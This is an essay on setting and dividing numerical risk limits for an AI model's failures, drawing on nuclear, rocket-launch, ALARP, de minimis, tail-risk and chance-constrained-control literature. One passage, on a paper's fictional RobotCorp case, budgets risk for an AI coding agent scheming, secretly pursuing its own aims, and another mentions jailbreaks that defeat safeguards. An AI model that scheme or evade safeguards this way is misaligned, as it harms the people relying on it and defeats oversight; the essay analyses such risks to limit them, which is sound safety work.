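The Commission can't count deaths from accidents that haven't happened, so it also uses an event that is easier to analyze, damage to the reactor core. Its benchmark is a core-damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year. If 400 reactors each just met it, we would expect core damage at one of them about once every 25 years. Core damage may not hurt anyone, because the containment building may hold, as it largely did at Three Mile Island in 1979. The benchmark is therefore useful only with an analysis of how often core damage leads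 to a release and how many people the release would harm. Developers who measure how often a model answers dangerous questions need a similar analysis of what happens after the model answers.

Launch regulators limit both the collective risk from a launch and the risk to each individual. *Safety criteria*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), gives the limits in force in August 2026. The collective limit for a launch is 10⁻⁴ expected casualties among the general public. The individual limit is a 10⁻⁶ probability that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty. The regulations allow staff at neighbouring sites twice the collective risk and ten times the individual risk.

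Both limits are needed. With only the collective limit, an operator could expose one person under the flight path to the entire 10⁻⁴ risk. The individual limit alone would allow a launch over a city of a million people who each face a risk of 10⁻⁶, for an expected one casualty per launch.

The assistant's operator has only a collective limit. In the earlier example, people ask about a particular drug interaction 100 times a day. If the 0.1 failures permitted a year all fell on these users, and each person asked once, each would run a risk of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The operator would still be within its collective limit, but each of these users would face a higher risk than the individual limit for a rocket launch allows.

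The launch rules also limit the harm a failure could do if it happened. For each phase of flight, an operator must be able to abort, or show that no reasonably foreseeable type of failure would cause more than 10⁻³ expected casualties, or demonstrate enough reliability to satisfy the regulator. A low probability of failure therefore does not automatically make a severe outcome acceptable.

In 2014, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety explained how to derive limits of this size. It started from a target for the yearly risk to people on the ground, set at a third of the risk from conventional aviation, with no public casualties statistically expected for many years. It then worked down to 10⁻⁴ per mission. Like the limit for each satellite, a per-mission limit derived this way becomes too loose as the number of missions grows. The total risk allowed also depends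 on which hazards regulators group under one limit. In a 2016 rule, the FAA combined the three main hazards of a launch into one total but gave launch and re-entry separate limits, so a mission that does both is allowed twice the risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Once an operator has met a fixed limit, the limit gives it no reason to reduce risk further. British safety law has another principle, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Someone who creates a risk must take every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

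Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines this principle with fixed limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a document that Bloomfield and Rushby trace to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. For a member of the public, the agency treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, applies the principle to risks of any size.

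Suppose the assistant already meets its limit of 0.1 expected severe failures a year, and a second filter would halve that number for $20 million a year. If we value the harm from one severe failure at $100 million, the filter would prevent an expected $5 million of harm a year, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, a regulator who took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than ten times the benefit would still require the filter, because it costs only four times the benefit.

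The principle suits a fast-changing technology because the requirement tightens whenever a safety measure gets cheaper. It also accounts for exposure. An operator with a hundredth of the traffic wouldn't have to buy the same $20 million filter, because it would prevent only a hundredth as much harm.

But ALARP does not produce a threshold that testers can check. It also requires estimating how much risk each measure removes, which may be as hard as estimating the failure rate. The operator usually knows far more about the costs of these measures than the regulator does. For a system as large as the assistant, ALARP works better as a second requirement below a fixed upper limit than as a replacement for that limit.

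### What AI companies have written down

xAI (2025) set the clearest numerical threshold in any AI company's framework. It required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test before deployment. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure.

If the assistant answered 1 in 20 of its 3.65 million hazardous queries, it would give about 182,000 dangerous answers a year. A dangerous answer doesn't always lead to catastrophe, just as core damage doesn't always lead to a death, and most people who ask such questions will never build a weapon. To stay within 0.1 severe failures a year, fewer than one in 1.8 million of these answers would have to lead to severe harm. The rate might be that low, but the criterion doesn't address it. It's also unclear how hard the test was. AI Lab Watch's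 *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised xAI for not specifying whether the 1 in 20 applied when users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI had also failed to specify how exceeding a threshold would lead to mitigation.

The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 no longer includes this criterion. In it, xAI (2026) commits to estimating the probability and severity of each major risk, comparing the result with a set of risk tiers, and including "appropriate safety margins". It gives no numerical limit for any of these, and the final decision is an overall judgement. The new framework is closer to a real risk limit in what it covers, because it considers harm as well as test scores. But outsiders cannot check an unspecified margin, whereas they could have checked the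 1 in 20 criterion against test results.

Much of the new vocabulary comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to describe and justify the criteria by which they judge a risk acceptable, including their risk tiers, and allow a safety margin for error in their assessments. The Code doesn't prescribe the size of the margin. If the assistant's operator chose a factor of ten, the assistant's threshold would fall from 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they have to define measurable tiers in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release.

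Those tiers describe what a model can do, and most companies' own frameworks work the same way. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, is meant to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and leaves less capable ones to the company's general procedures. A capability threshold is much easier to test than a probability of catastrophe. Developers can test whether a model helps a beginner with a step in making a pathogen, and can prepare safeguards before it does.

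However, a capability threshold does not depend on exposure. If the assistant's traffic grew tenfold, its capabilities would stay the same and no threshold would trigger. To connect the two, a developer has to show that the safeguards required at each level of capability keep the total risk below a stated tolerance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks, and every company scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Future of Life Institute found outcome-based thresholds only at Meta, and judged its trigger for mitigation too high.

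### Where the law draws the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk by severity and gives no probability, so the definition can't be converted into a threshold per query. As xAI quotes it, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident and one of several listed causes, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

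The restriction to single incidents also excludes harm spread across many separate incidents, which scale makes likely. An assistant could contribute to 1,000 separate deaths in a year without meeting this definition, even though contributing to a single accident with 51 deaths could meet it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when AI replicates them on a vast scale. An operator who copies the legal definition into a safety case will leave these harms out of the total.

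Under the same law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies an incentive not to publish precise limits, because it is easier to prove that a company violated a precise limit than that it broke a promise to keep appropriate margins.

### Dividing the total within one company

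*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) gives an example of explicitly dividing a total risk limit. A fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, wants to use an AI coding agent. The probability that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months, defined as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, must be below 1 in 10,000. The paper allocates half of this limit, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that doesn't. It then splits the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims, with 1 in 40,000 for each.

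The shares add up because the case assigns every scenario to exactly one branch, and a scenario with several causes goes to the dominant one. Scheming could do harm through the robots' software or through the company's other systems, and the case hasn't yet divided the scheming allowance between the two. But the 1 in 40,000 it already claims for the software alone is the whole allowance, which leaves nothing for the other systems.

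The total limit of 1 in 10,000 is weaker still. The case lists as an open problem that nobody has derived it, and dividing it carefully doesn't make it less arbitrary. The limit also covers only three months. If RobotCorp renewed it every quarter, it would accept about a 1 in 2,500 chance of unacceptable harm a year, and 1,000 companies doing the same would together expect 0.4 unacceptable harms a year.

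### Who owns the total

A company's own risk limit doesn't account for the risk the public faces from other companies. If ten developers the size of the assistant's operator each accept 0.1 severe failures a year, the public should expect one a year, even though every safety case meets its limit. Likewise, if 500 businesses build products on one developer's model and each accepts 0.1 severe failures a year, their limits add up to 50 a year, and a single flaw in the model could affect all 500 products.

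Nobody currently has the job of keeping this sum within bounds. European regulators receive the signatories' frameworks, but they can't add up tolerances that aren't stated as numbers. Some companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry.

Someone who can see the whole industry's exposure, most plausibly a regulator, therefore has to set the total. The regulator could choose a yearly limit for the public and divide it by everyone's traffic. With ten operators of equal size and a yearly total of 0.1, the failure rate per query could be at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same maximum would apply to popular and small systems, and the regulator would have to lower it as total use grew. This requires an agreed definition of failure and traffic figures that companies rarely publish, so it won't happen quickly. Until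 it does, an operator can at least state what fraction of a tolerable public total it is claiming.

### Are numerical limits premature?

Many people who work on AI risk would call a threshold such as 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ false precision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus, with risk-management standards that mostly predate general-purpose models. xAI's 2026 framework calls the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios difficult to predict. If nobody can estimate the risk, a numerical limit may only encourage developers to invent an estimate that meets it. RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation, which shows how easily a developer can choose a number without first having reasons for it.

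This is a serious objection to approving a system because its estimated risk is below a line, but a much weaker objection to stating the line. How much harm people will tolerate is a value judgement, and it doesn't have to wait for better measurements. As Stelling and colleagues argue, a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders then find it hard to scrutinise the choice or notice when it weakens. They add that once one company makes a specific commitment, it is harder for others to call such a commitment premature.

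Some estimates are still possible without experience. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help more with estimating the size of a loss than its probability, and a limit on expected failures needs both.

Aviation's regulators began with a rough accident rate and an arbitrary count of 100, and they never decided a case on the resulting number alone. AI developers could do the same by publishing a total risk limit, showing how they derived the threshold from it, and following design rules that apply whatever the estimate. If the evidence can't show that the assistant meets the threshold of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³, the operator learns how far the evidence falls short, which it could not learn from a promise to keep risk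 acceptable.

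## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Every safety case leaves out some scenarios. The assistant's case leaves out queries in languages that nobody on the team could read, because only one query in 100 million is in such a language. This omission relies on the de minimis principle, which holds that we may disregard a risk if its probability is low enough. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The philosopher Martin Smith points out that people also commonly ignore small risks in daily life, such as when they drive without taking into account that they might die in a crash.

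*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) distinguishes accepting a risk, which involves weighing it first, from treating it as de minimis, which means ignoring it without weighing it. The operator accepts 0.1 severe failures a year, but nobody weighed the risk from the unreadable languages.

### The case for a cut-off

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, considers the most promising defence of ignoring very small probabilities to be that analysts can't examine every possibility. Adler gives the example of a regulator who wants to know how a chemical's danger rises with the dose. Infinitely many curves could describe the relationship, and a reasonable analyst would give a very large number of them some chance of being right, so most have to be dropped if the analysis is to be finished. A decision-maker with unlimited mental powers wouldn't need to drop any and would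 weight every outcome by its probability, however small. Even for real regulators, nobody has worked out how to tell a justified shortcut from an unjustified one.

Tiny probabilities are also mostly guesswork. If an event has never happened, we can't learn from experience whether its chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion a year, and multiplying such a guess by an enormous loss can produce almost any answer. But this ignorance also undermines the cut-off, because if it lies between those two values, an analyst can't tell which side the scenario falls on.

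The last argument is that without a cut-off, people could block any action by citing any catastrophe they can imagine. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen describes an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you, by magic, with a thousand quadrillion days of happy life. If you give the promise one chance in a quadrillion, the expected return is 1,000 happy days, and you should apparently hand over the wallet. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that we should round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise a critic could block a spelling correction to the assistant by describing a chain of events in which it ends humanity, and another critic could object to leaving the spelling alone on the same grounds.

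Most everyday cases don't require us to ignore small probabilities. Adler notes that a rule against any action with a one in a million chance of killing someone could forbid ordinary driving. The benefits of driving justify it, and we can weigh them against the risk without pretending that the risk is zero. Pascal's mugging is harder because the promised reward is so large that such a comparison always favors paying the mugger. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find that approaches have implausible consequences whether they accept or reject such gambles.

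### Splitting risks and adding them up

Ignoring small probabilities requires a cut-off. Martin Peterson examined several proposals for one in 2002, and Lundgren and Stefánsson retell his objections. One proposal is to ignore risks no larger than those that occur naturally, but radon is natural and dangerous. Another is to ignore harms that nobody could detect afterwards. Suppose three substances each add half a percentage point to the risk of death, in groups where that risk was previously 0%, 1% and 10%. Each substance kills equally often, but the deaths are easy to attribute in the 0% group and impossible to distinguish from chance in the 10% group. A fixed number such as one in a million is arbitrary, since nothing important changes just above it. Peterson settled for a vague limit, with some risks clearly below it. His example was a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹², which nobody seems to doubt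 is negligible.

A lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² for each of eight billion people adds up to 0.008 expected deaths, which looks negligible. But the assistant's certificate has the same upper limit on failures per query, which would allow 0.365 severe failures a year, more than the operator accepts. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that any sensible limit for ignoring small probabilities must therefore depend on how many people are exposed, and that this leads to a dilemma.

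To put numbers on Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument, suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one in a million chance of dying. They live in 10,000 towns of 1,000 people, and each town council ignores any risk with less than a 1% chance of killing one of its residents. The chance in each town is 0.1%, so every council ignores the chemical. Across the country, however, the expected number of deaths is ten, so applying the cut-off locally means ignoring a chemical that is almost certain to kill someone. To apply the cut-off globally, someone would have to add up the effects on the whole population over time, including the effects of other chemicals that regulators may approve later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no real decision-maker can do that.

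Individuals who each round their own risk to zero would make the same mistake as the councils. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen accepts that discounting small probabilities for each individual can give a different result from discounting them for the population, and uses this mismatch to block an argument in population ethics. The same mismatch is a serious problem for the operator of a service that handles a billion queries a day.

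Analysts can push a risk below a probability threshold by dividing it into smaller scenarios. Suppose the assistant's analysts drop every scenario with a probability below one in a billion per query. The unreadable languages together have a probability of ten in a billion, so they stay in. But if the analysts list 20 languages separately, each with a probability of 0.5 in a billion, all 20 drop out, even though the traffic and the danger are the same. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, counts this dependence on description among the problems with excluding improbable states. Another is that agents ignore how bad an excluded outcome would be, so they treat a risk of one death like an equally probable risk of a million deaths.

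Smith has proposed deciding which possibilities to ignore by how abnormal they are, not how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that this version still has the weaknesses of a cut-off. Smith has since defended the proposal against their criticism.

Small risks also add up through repetition. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit includes ignoring small chances among several mistakes in moral reasoning about numbers. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less, even though each component of a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, we should expect a catastrophe every ten days on average. Parfit allows that we can often ignore a small chance when little is at stake, but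 not when the stakes are very high or when many people run the risk. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) adds that it is hard to dismiss small chances of affecting humanity's long-term future without also dismissing the reasons for wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer reactors.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also raise an objection that doesn't depend on numbers. In their example, a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. If the committee ignores that risk completely, it has to rate the paints as equally good, although the safer one is plainly better. The same rule would let an operator turn down a free safeguard because it protects only against something improbable.

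### One user, many users

A user who asks the assistant one question takes one small gamble, while the operator who decides how it answers takes 3.65 × 10¹¹ such gambles a year. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that users and designers may reasonably want an artificial agent to take different attitudes to risk, even when they agree on how likely and how bad each outcome is.

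In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian while another car comes up behind it in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two people in the other car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing. Many people would still stay in lane, to rule out killing two people, and Thoma does not think that is irrational or immoral.

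Suppose a designer has to settle 100,000 such cases at once. Always staying in lane leads to an expected 300 deaths. Always changing lanes leads to an expected 200, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250. Staying in lane, the cautious choice for one driver, is therefore almost certain to kill more people overall. Thoma concludes that designers who look at the aggregate should simply minimise expected deaths. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, extends this reasoning to individuals, because each decision a person makes belongs to a longer series.

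The designer can't round the 0.1% down to zero, as a driver might be tempted to, because over 100,000 cases it means about 100 fatal crashes.

Thoma's calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that a single software fault determines the outcome of every case. Always changing lanes then carries a 0.1% chance of 200,000 deaths, and always staying carries a 0.3% chance of 100,000. The expected totals are still 200 and 300, but having many cases no longer makes the actual total predictable. The designer faces the driver's original choice on an enormous scale, and has as much reason as the driver to avoid the worse disaster. Because one model answers all the assistant's queries, some of the assistant's risks will be correlated in this way.

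Thoma doesn't say whose perspective should take priority. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and users may have to live with the consequences of choices they would never have made. But a designer's decision settles thousands of cases, even if the designer doesn't consider them together. The designer's perspective is the natural one for deciding which scenarios to leave out of a safety case, because users don't make that decision.

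### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

A cut-off based only on probability sets the same threshold for a rude answer as for a pandemic. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed concern about human extinction from AI.

One way to make this exact is to ignore a scenario only if its probability multiplied by its loss is below some small amount. If the amount is 0.001 expected deaths a year, the operator can ignore a scenario that would kill one person when its yearly probability is below 1 in 1,000. For a scenario that would kill 10,000 people, the threshold is 1 in 10 million. This rule accounts for severity but doesn't solve the problem of splitting, because a thousand scenarios just below the threshold could together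 add up to almost one expected death a year. Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma also applies to this version.

Price also concludes that someone who wants to set aside a possible catastrophe needs a stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it, and has to consider the chance of being wrong. Hospitals similarly accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the managers would have ignored a danger that the engineers would have kept in their analysis.

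Price concedes that paralysis is a reasonable worry, since his principle might prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster is big enough. He replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the objection hardly matters for AI because the probabilities experts have claimed are far from tiny. This is a good reply to people who refuse to discuss extinction at all, but it helps less with a safety case, which also has to address scenarios that everyone considers extremely unlikely. For those, expertise can at least separate scenarios whose mechanism specialists can describe, such as an answer helping someone make a pathogen, from those nobody can explain, such as the stranger's magic.

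### When the tail decides the answer

Economists have argued over whether a cost-benefit analysis can leave out extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under some conditions it can't, however rare those outcomes are. His argument depends on "fat" tails, in which the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. An analyst can cut off a thin-tailed distribution at some point and know that the rest hardly affects the answer, but can't generally assume this when the tail is fat.

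Weitzman's fat tails come from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. The true spread may be larger than a limited record suggests, and allowing for that makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if we knew the spread. More data helps, but data is scarce on events far outside experience. Weitzman made a deliberately rough estimate of a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, based on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and an allowance for gases that warming itself releases.

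The other ingredient is how much more an extra dollar is worth as people become poorer. Many economic models let its value rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose there is an endless series of possible disasters, each of which would leave people with half as much as the one before. If each is 8 times less likely than the last and makes a dollar 4 times as valuable, each adds half as much to the expected value of a dollar as the one before, and the total is finite. If each makes a dollar 16 times as valuable, each adds twice as much as the one before, and the total is infinite. By this analysis, it would then be worth sacrificing almost anything today to have a little more after the disaster. Weitzman avoids the infinity by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but then the result depends heavily on that value.

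Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail isn't enough to produce the infinite result. Either the tail has to be very fat or people's aversion to loss very strong, and the value of a dollar also has to rise without limit. That last assumption implies that we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting us were 10 to the power of minus a million. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic. He also argues from ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming, which rules out the infinite result.

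Nordhaus then looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. As a rough summary, he found that a collapse becomes about 8 times less likely with each halving of what remains of the economy. He concluded that the value of a dollar would have to rise at least 16-fold with each halving to give an infinite result, which he thought beyond the level normally observed. The correct figure is 8-fold. He got 16 because he put the exponent of a cumulative distribution into a formula meant for a density. The required rise may still be beyond the level normally observed, but by a smaller margin.

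Nordhaus's most useful contribution for a safety case is a test of whether a probability cut-off matters. An engineer writing a building code might plan only for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year. The engineer then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes a good deal but eventually settles, the tail matters. If it keeps growing, no cut-off gives the right answer.

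Here is the test applied to the assistant, in an invented case where incidents ten times as deadly are only five times as rare:

| Deaths per incident | Incidents a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.00064 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.000128 | 1.28 |

In this case the assistant would meet the operator's limit, with 0.1 incidents a year in total. If the analysts ignore any type of incident with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, they drop the last two rows, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 1,300 a year but account for 77% of the expected deaths. If incidents ten times as deadly were 100 times as rare, the same cut-off would remove only 10% of the expected deaths. The total can't be infinite, because the number of people alive limits how many can die, but the tail can still dominate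 the decision.

Even a catastrophic tail risk doesn't always affect a choice. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they don't affect which policy is best. Similarly, the operator can leave out a catastrophe that is equally likely whether or not the assistant runs, but not one that the assistant makes slightly more likely.

Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up disagreeing less than their exchange suggests. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) called it implausible that rare disasters would have little influence on an economic analysis of the climate. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) agreed that such events need careful analysis, and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

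### Applying the cut-off to a whole policy

Many of these objections apply to cut-offs for single events or single decisions. Pruss (2022) suggests discounting small probabilities when we choose between policies instead, so that a small risk taken many times is counted at its combined probability, which may not be small. The operator could treat a year of running the assistant under its current rules as one policy.

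This deals with both Parfit's reactors and the split languages. The assistant receives about ten queries a day in the unreadable languages, whether the analysts list those languages as one group or as 20, so the analysts can't dismiss such queries as improbable. They can still ignore Pascal's mugger, because his promise remains extremely improbable even after a year of such offers.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma becomes less severe but doesn't disappear, because the operator could still choose a convenient policy to measure, such as one product in one country for one month. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, found that a cut-off is usually harmless or beneficial, but that the actual level of risk it allows can differ greatly from the stated level. He recommends judging a cut-off by the whole portfolio of risks. For an operator, that means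 fixing the scope before the analysis and counting every product that uses the model.

An operator can add up the excluded risks without fully studying each one. For example, an automatic language detector can count the unreadable queries, and the operator can assume the worst about how the assistant answers them. The argument from limited attention therefore still holds for groups of cases that someone can recognise and count, but it doesn't justify assuming that failures nobody has thought of are rare.

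The playground paint is still a problem, because a negligible total is not zero. Analysts can reasonably use a cut-off to decide where to stop studying, but they shouldn't use it to treat two options as equal or to refuse a free safeguard.

Price's and Weitzman's arguments still hold in full. The 1 in 1,300 probability in the table already covers the whole year, and ignoring it would still hide most of the expected deaths. Before leaving out even a small yearly probability, the operator needs evidence about how many people the excluded incidents could kill.

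## Dividing a risk limit among steps: chance-constrained control

The assistant's operator divides its yearly limit equally among 365 billion queries. Control engineers, who write the software that steers drones, trucks and spacecraft, face the same task on a smaller scale. Their software has to turn a limit on the chance of a crash over a whole journey into a safety margin at every moment. They have found that equal shares can be wasteful, and that a limit can fail without anyone noticing when the software keeps revising its plan.

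### A vehicle, a storm and a limit

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small self-flying aircraft that carries a passenger across Massachusetts. It has to avoid a no-fly zone and a storm, but wind pushes it off course and nobody knows exactly where the storm will be. The shortest route runs along the storm's edge, where a slight gust would push the aircraft in. A wider detour is safer but longer, and if gusts can be of any size, no detour reduces the risk to zero. The passenger therefore sets a limit on the risk, and the planner looks for the shortest route within that limit.

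Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the aircraft's state (its position and velocity) at each of n steps. If ρ (rho) is the risk limit for the whole flight, the requirement is

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are all safe) ≥ 1 − ρ.

Engineers call this a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. An individual chance constraint covers one step at a time and requires P(xᵢ is safe) ≥ 1 − ρᵢ for each i. Both kinds treat flying through the storm's edge and flying through its centre as equally bad, a weakness the next section addresses.

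Constraints on individual steps are a poor guide to the safety of the whole journey. Suppose each of 1,000 steps is 99% safe. If the steps are independent, the aircraft has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing without a violation. If all the steps fail together or not at all, the chance is 99%. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of a robot submarine that maps the seafloor for up to 20 hours without supervision. Its owner cares about the chance of losing it over the whole mission rather than in any particular second.

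The joint probability is the one that matters, but it is very hard to calculate because it requires adding up every combination of disturbances over the whole mission. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) says that simulation may be the only general method, and that even simulation can take too much computing.

### Boole's inequality

Engineers usually get round this by replacing the joint constraint with individual ones that are strict enough to guarantee it. Let Fᵢ be the event that step i is unsafe. The mission fails if at least one of these events happens, and Boole's inequality limits the chance of that:

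P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ).

The inequality holds because every failed flight contains at least one unsafe step, so a million flights can't include more failed flights than unsafe steps. Dividing both counts by a million gives the two sides of the inequality. If the planner keeps the risk of each step i below a share ρᵢ, and the shares add up to no more than ρ, the chance that the mission fails is at most ρ. This is true even if the steps aren't independent.

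The drawback is that the sum counts a flight with several unsafe steps several times. Ono and his co-authors calculate how much this overstates the risk. If no flight can have two unsafe steps, the sum is exact. If all 1,000 steps always fail together, a planner that divides a 1% limit equally among them achieves a true risk of 0.001%, a thousandth of the limit. If the steps are independent, the true risk is 0.995%, so the plan is only slightly more cautious than the limit requires.

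Ono and colleagues think that most practical problems are close to the exact case. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) disagree. They consider the division very conservative for long missions because it ignores how failures cluster in time. I think much depends on the length of the time step. An aircraft inside a storm is still inside it a tenth of a second later. Shortening the steps from one second to a tenth of a second makes each step's share of the risk limit ten times smaller, although the danger hardly changes.

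Dividing the limit isn't conservative at all for the assistant, because the assistant's operator limits the expected number of failures, which stays the same even if failures cluster. If the operator had limited the chance of any failure in a year, equal shares could be far too strict for failures with a common cause.

### What a smaller share costs

Suppose a drone flies beside a wall for 1,000 steps while gusts push it sideways. If the risk limit ρ = 0.01 is divided equally among the steps, each step may carry a risk of 10⁻⁵. The planner has to convert that risk into a distance from the wall.

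The usual assumption is that the error is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), so the margin is a number of standard deviations that depends only on the share. A step with a risk of 1% needs a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, while a step with a risk of 10⁻⁵, a thousand times smaller, needs 4.26, which is less than twice as large.

Now suppose the error X has a heavy tail, with P(X > x) = x⁻² for x above one metre. A 1% risk then requires a margin of 10 metres, and a risk of 10⁻⁵ one of 316 metres. The margin has to be in metres because this distribution's standard deviation is infinite. The last row of the table applies the same two formulas to the assistant's threshold per query.

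| Allowed risk per step | Gaussian margin (standard deviations) | Heavy-tailed margin (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 316 |
| 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.21 | 1.9 million |

An engineer can meet almost any risk limit by adding a little more margin if the errors are Gaussian. But if the distribution has a heavy tail, the required margin soon becomes impossibly large as the limit tightens, and the engineer has to remove the source of the large errors instead. Engineers may not be able to tell which case applies from ordinary operating data, because the two distributions can look alike where most of the data lies.

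Priore, Oishi and Petersen (2022), in *Approximate Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Time Invariant Systems with Heavy-tailed Disturbances*, observe that engineers often choose the Gaussian for mathematical convenience, and list faulty thrusters, faulty sensors and solar flares among the causes of heavy tails in spaceflight. Yet *Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses Gaussian margins to replan a rocket's ascent after a fault. Those margins may be accurate enough for the faults it considers, but the Gaussian assumption especially needs checking after a fault. Some planners instead assume that disturbances have a maximum size, which a later section examines.

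To plan satellite rendezvous, Priore and colleagues model disturbances with Student's t, a heavy-tailed distribution. A single random number scales every disturbance in the mission, so if it takes an extreme value, the disturbances are likely to be large at every step. This common cause violates the assumption that a large disturbance at one step is unrelated to the disturbance at the next.

### Larger shares where safety is expensive

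Equal shares are simple but rarely give the most efficient plan that meets the limit. Ono and Williams explain why with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver leaves a wide margin on the straights and takes most of the permitted risk at the corners. Choosing the shares this way is called risk allocation.

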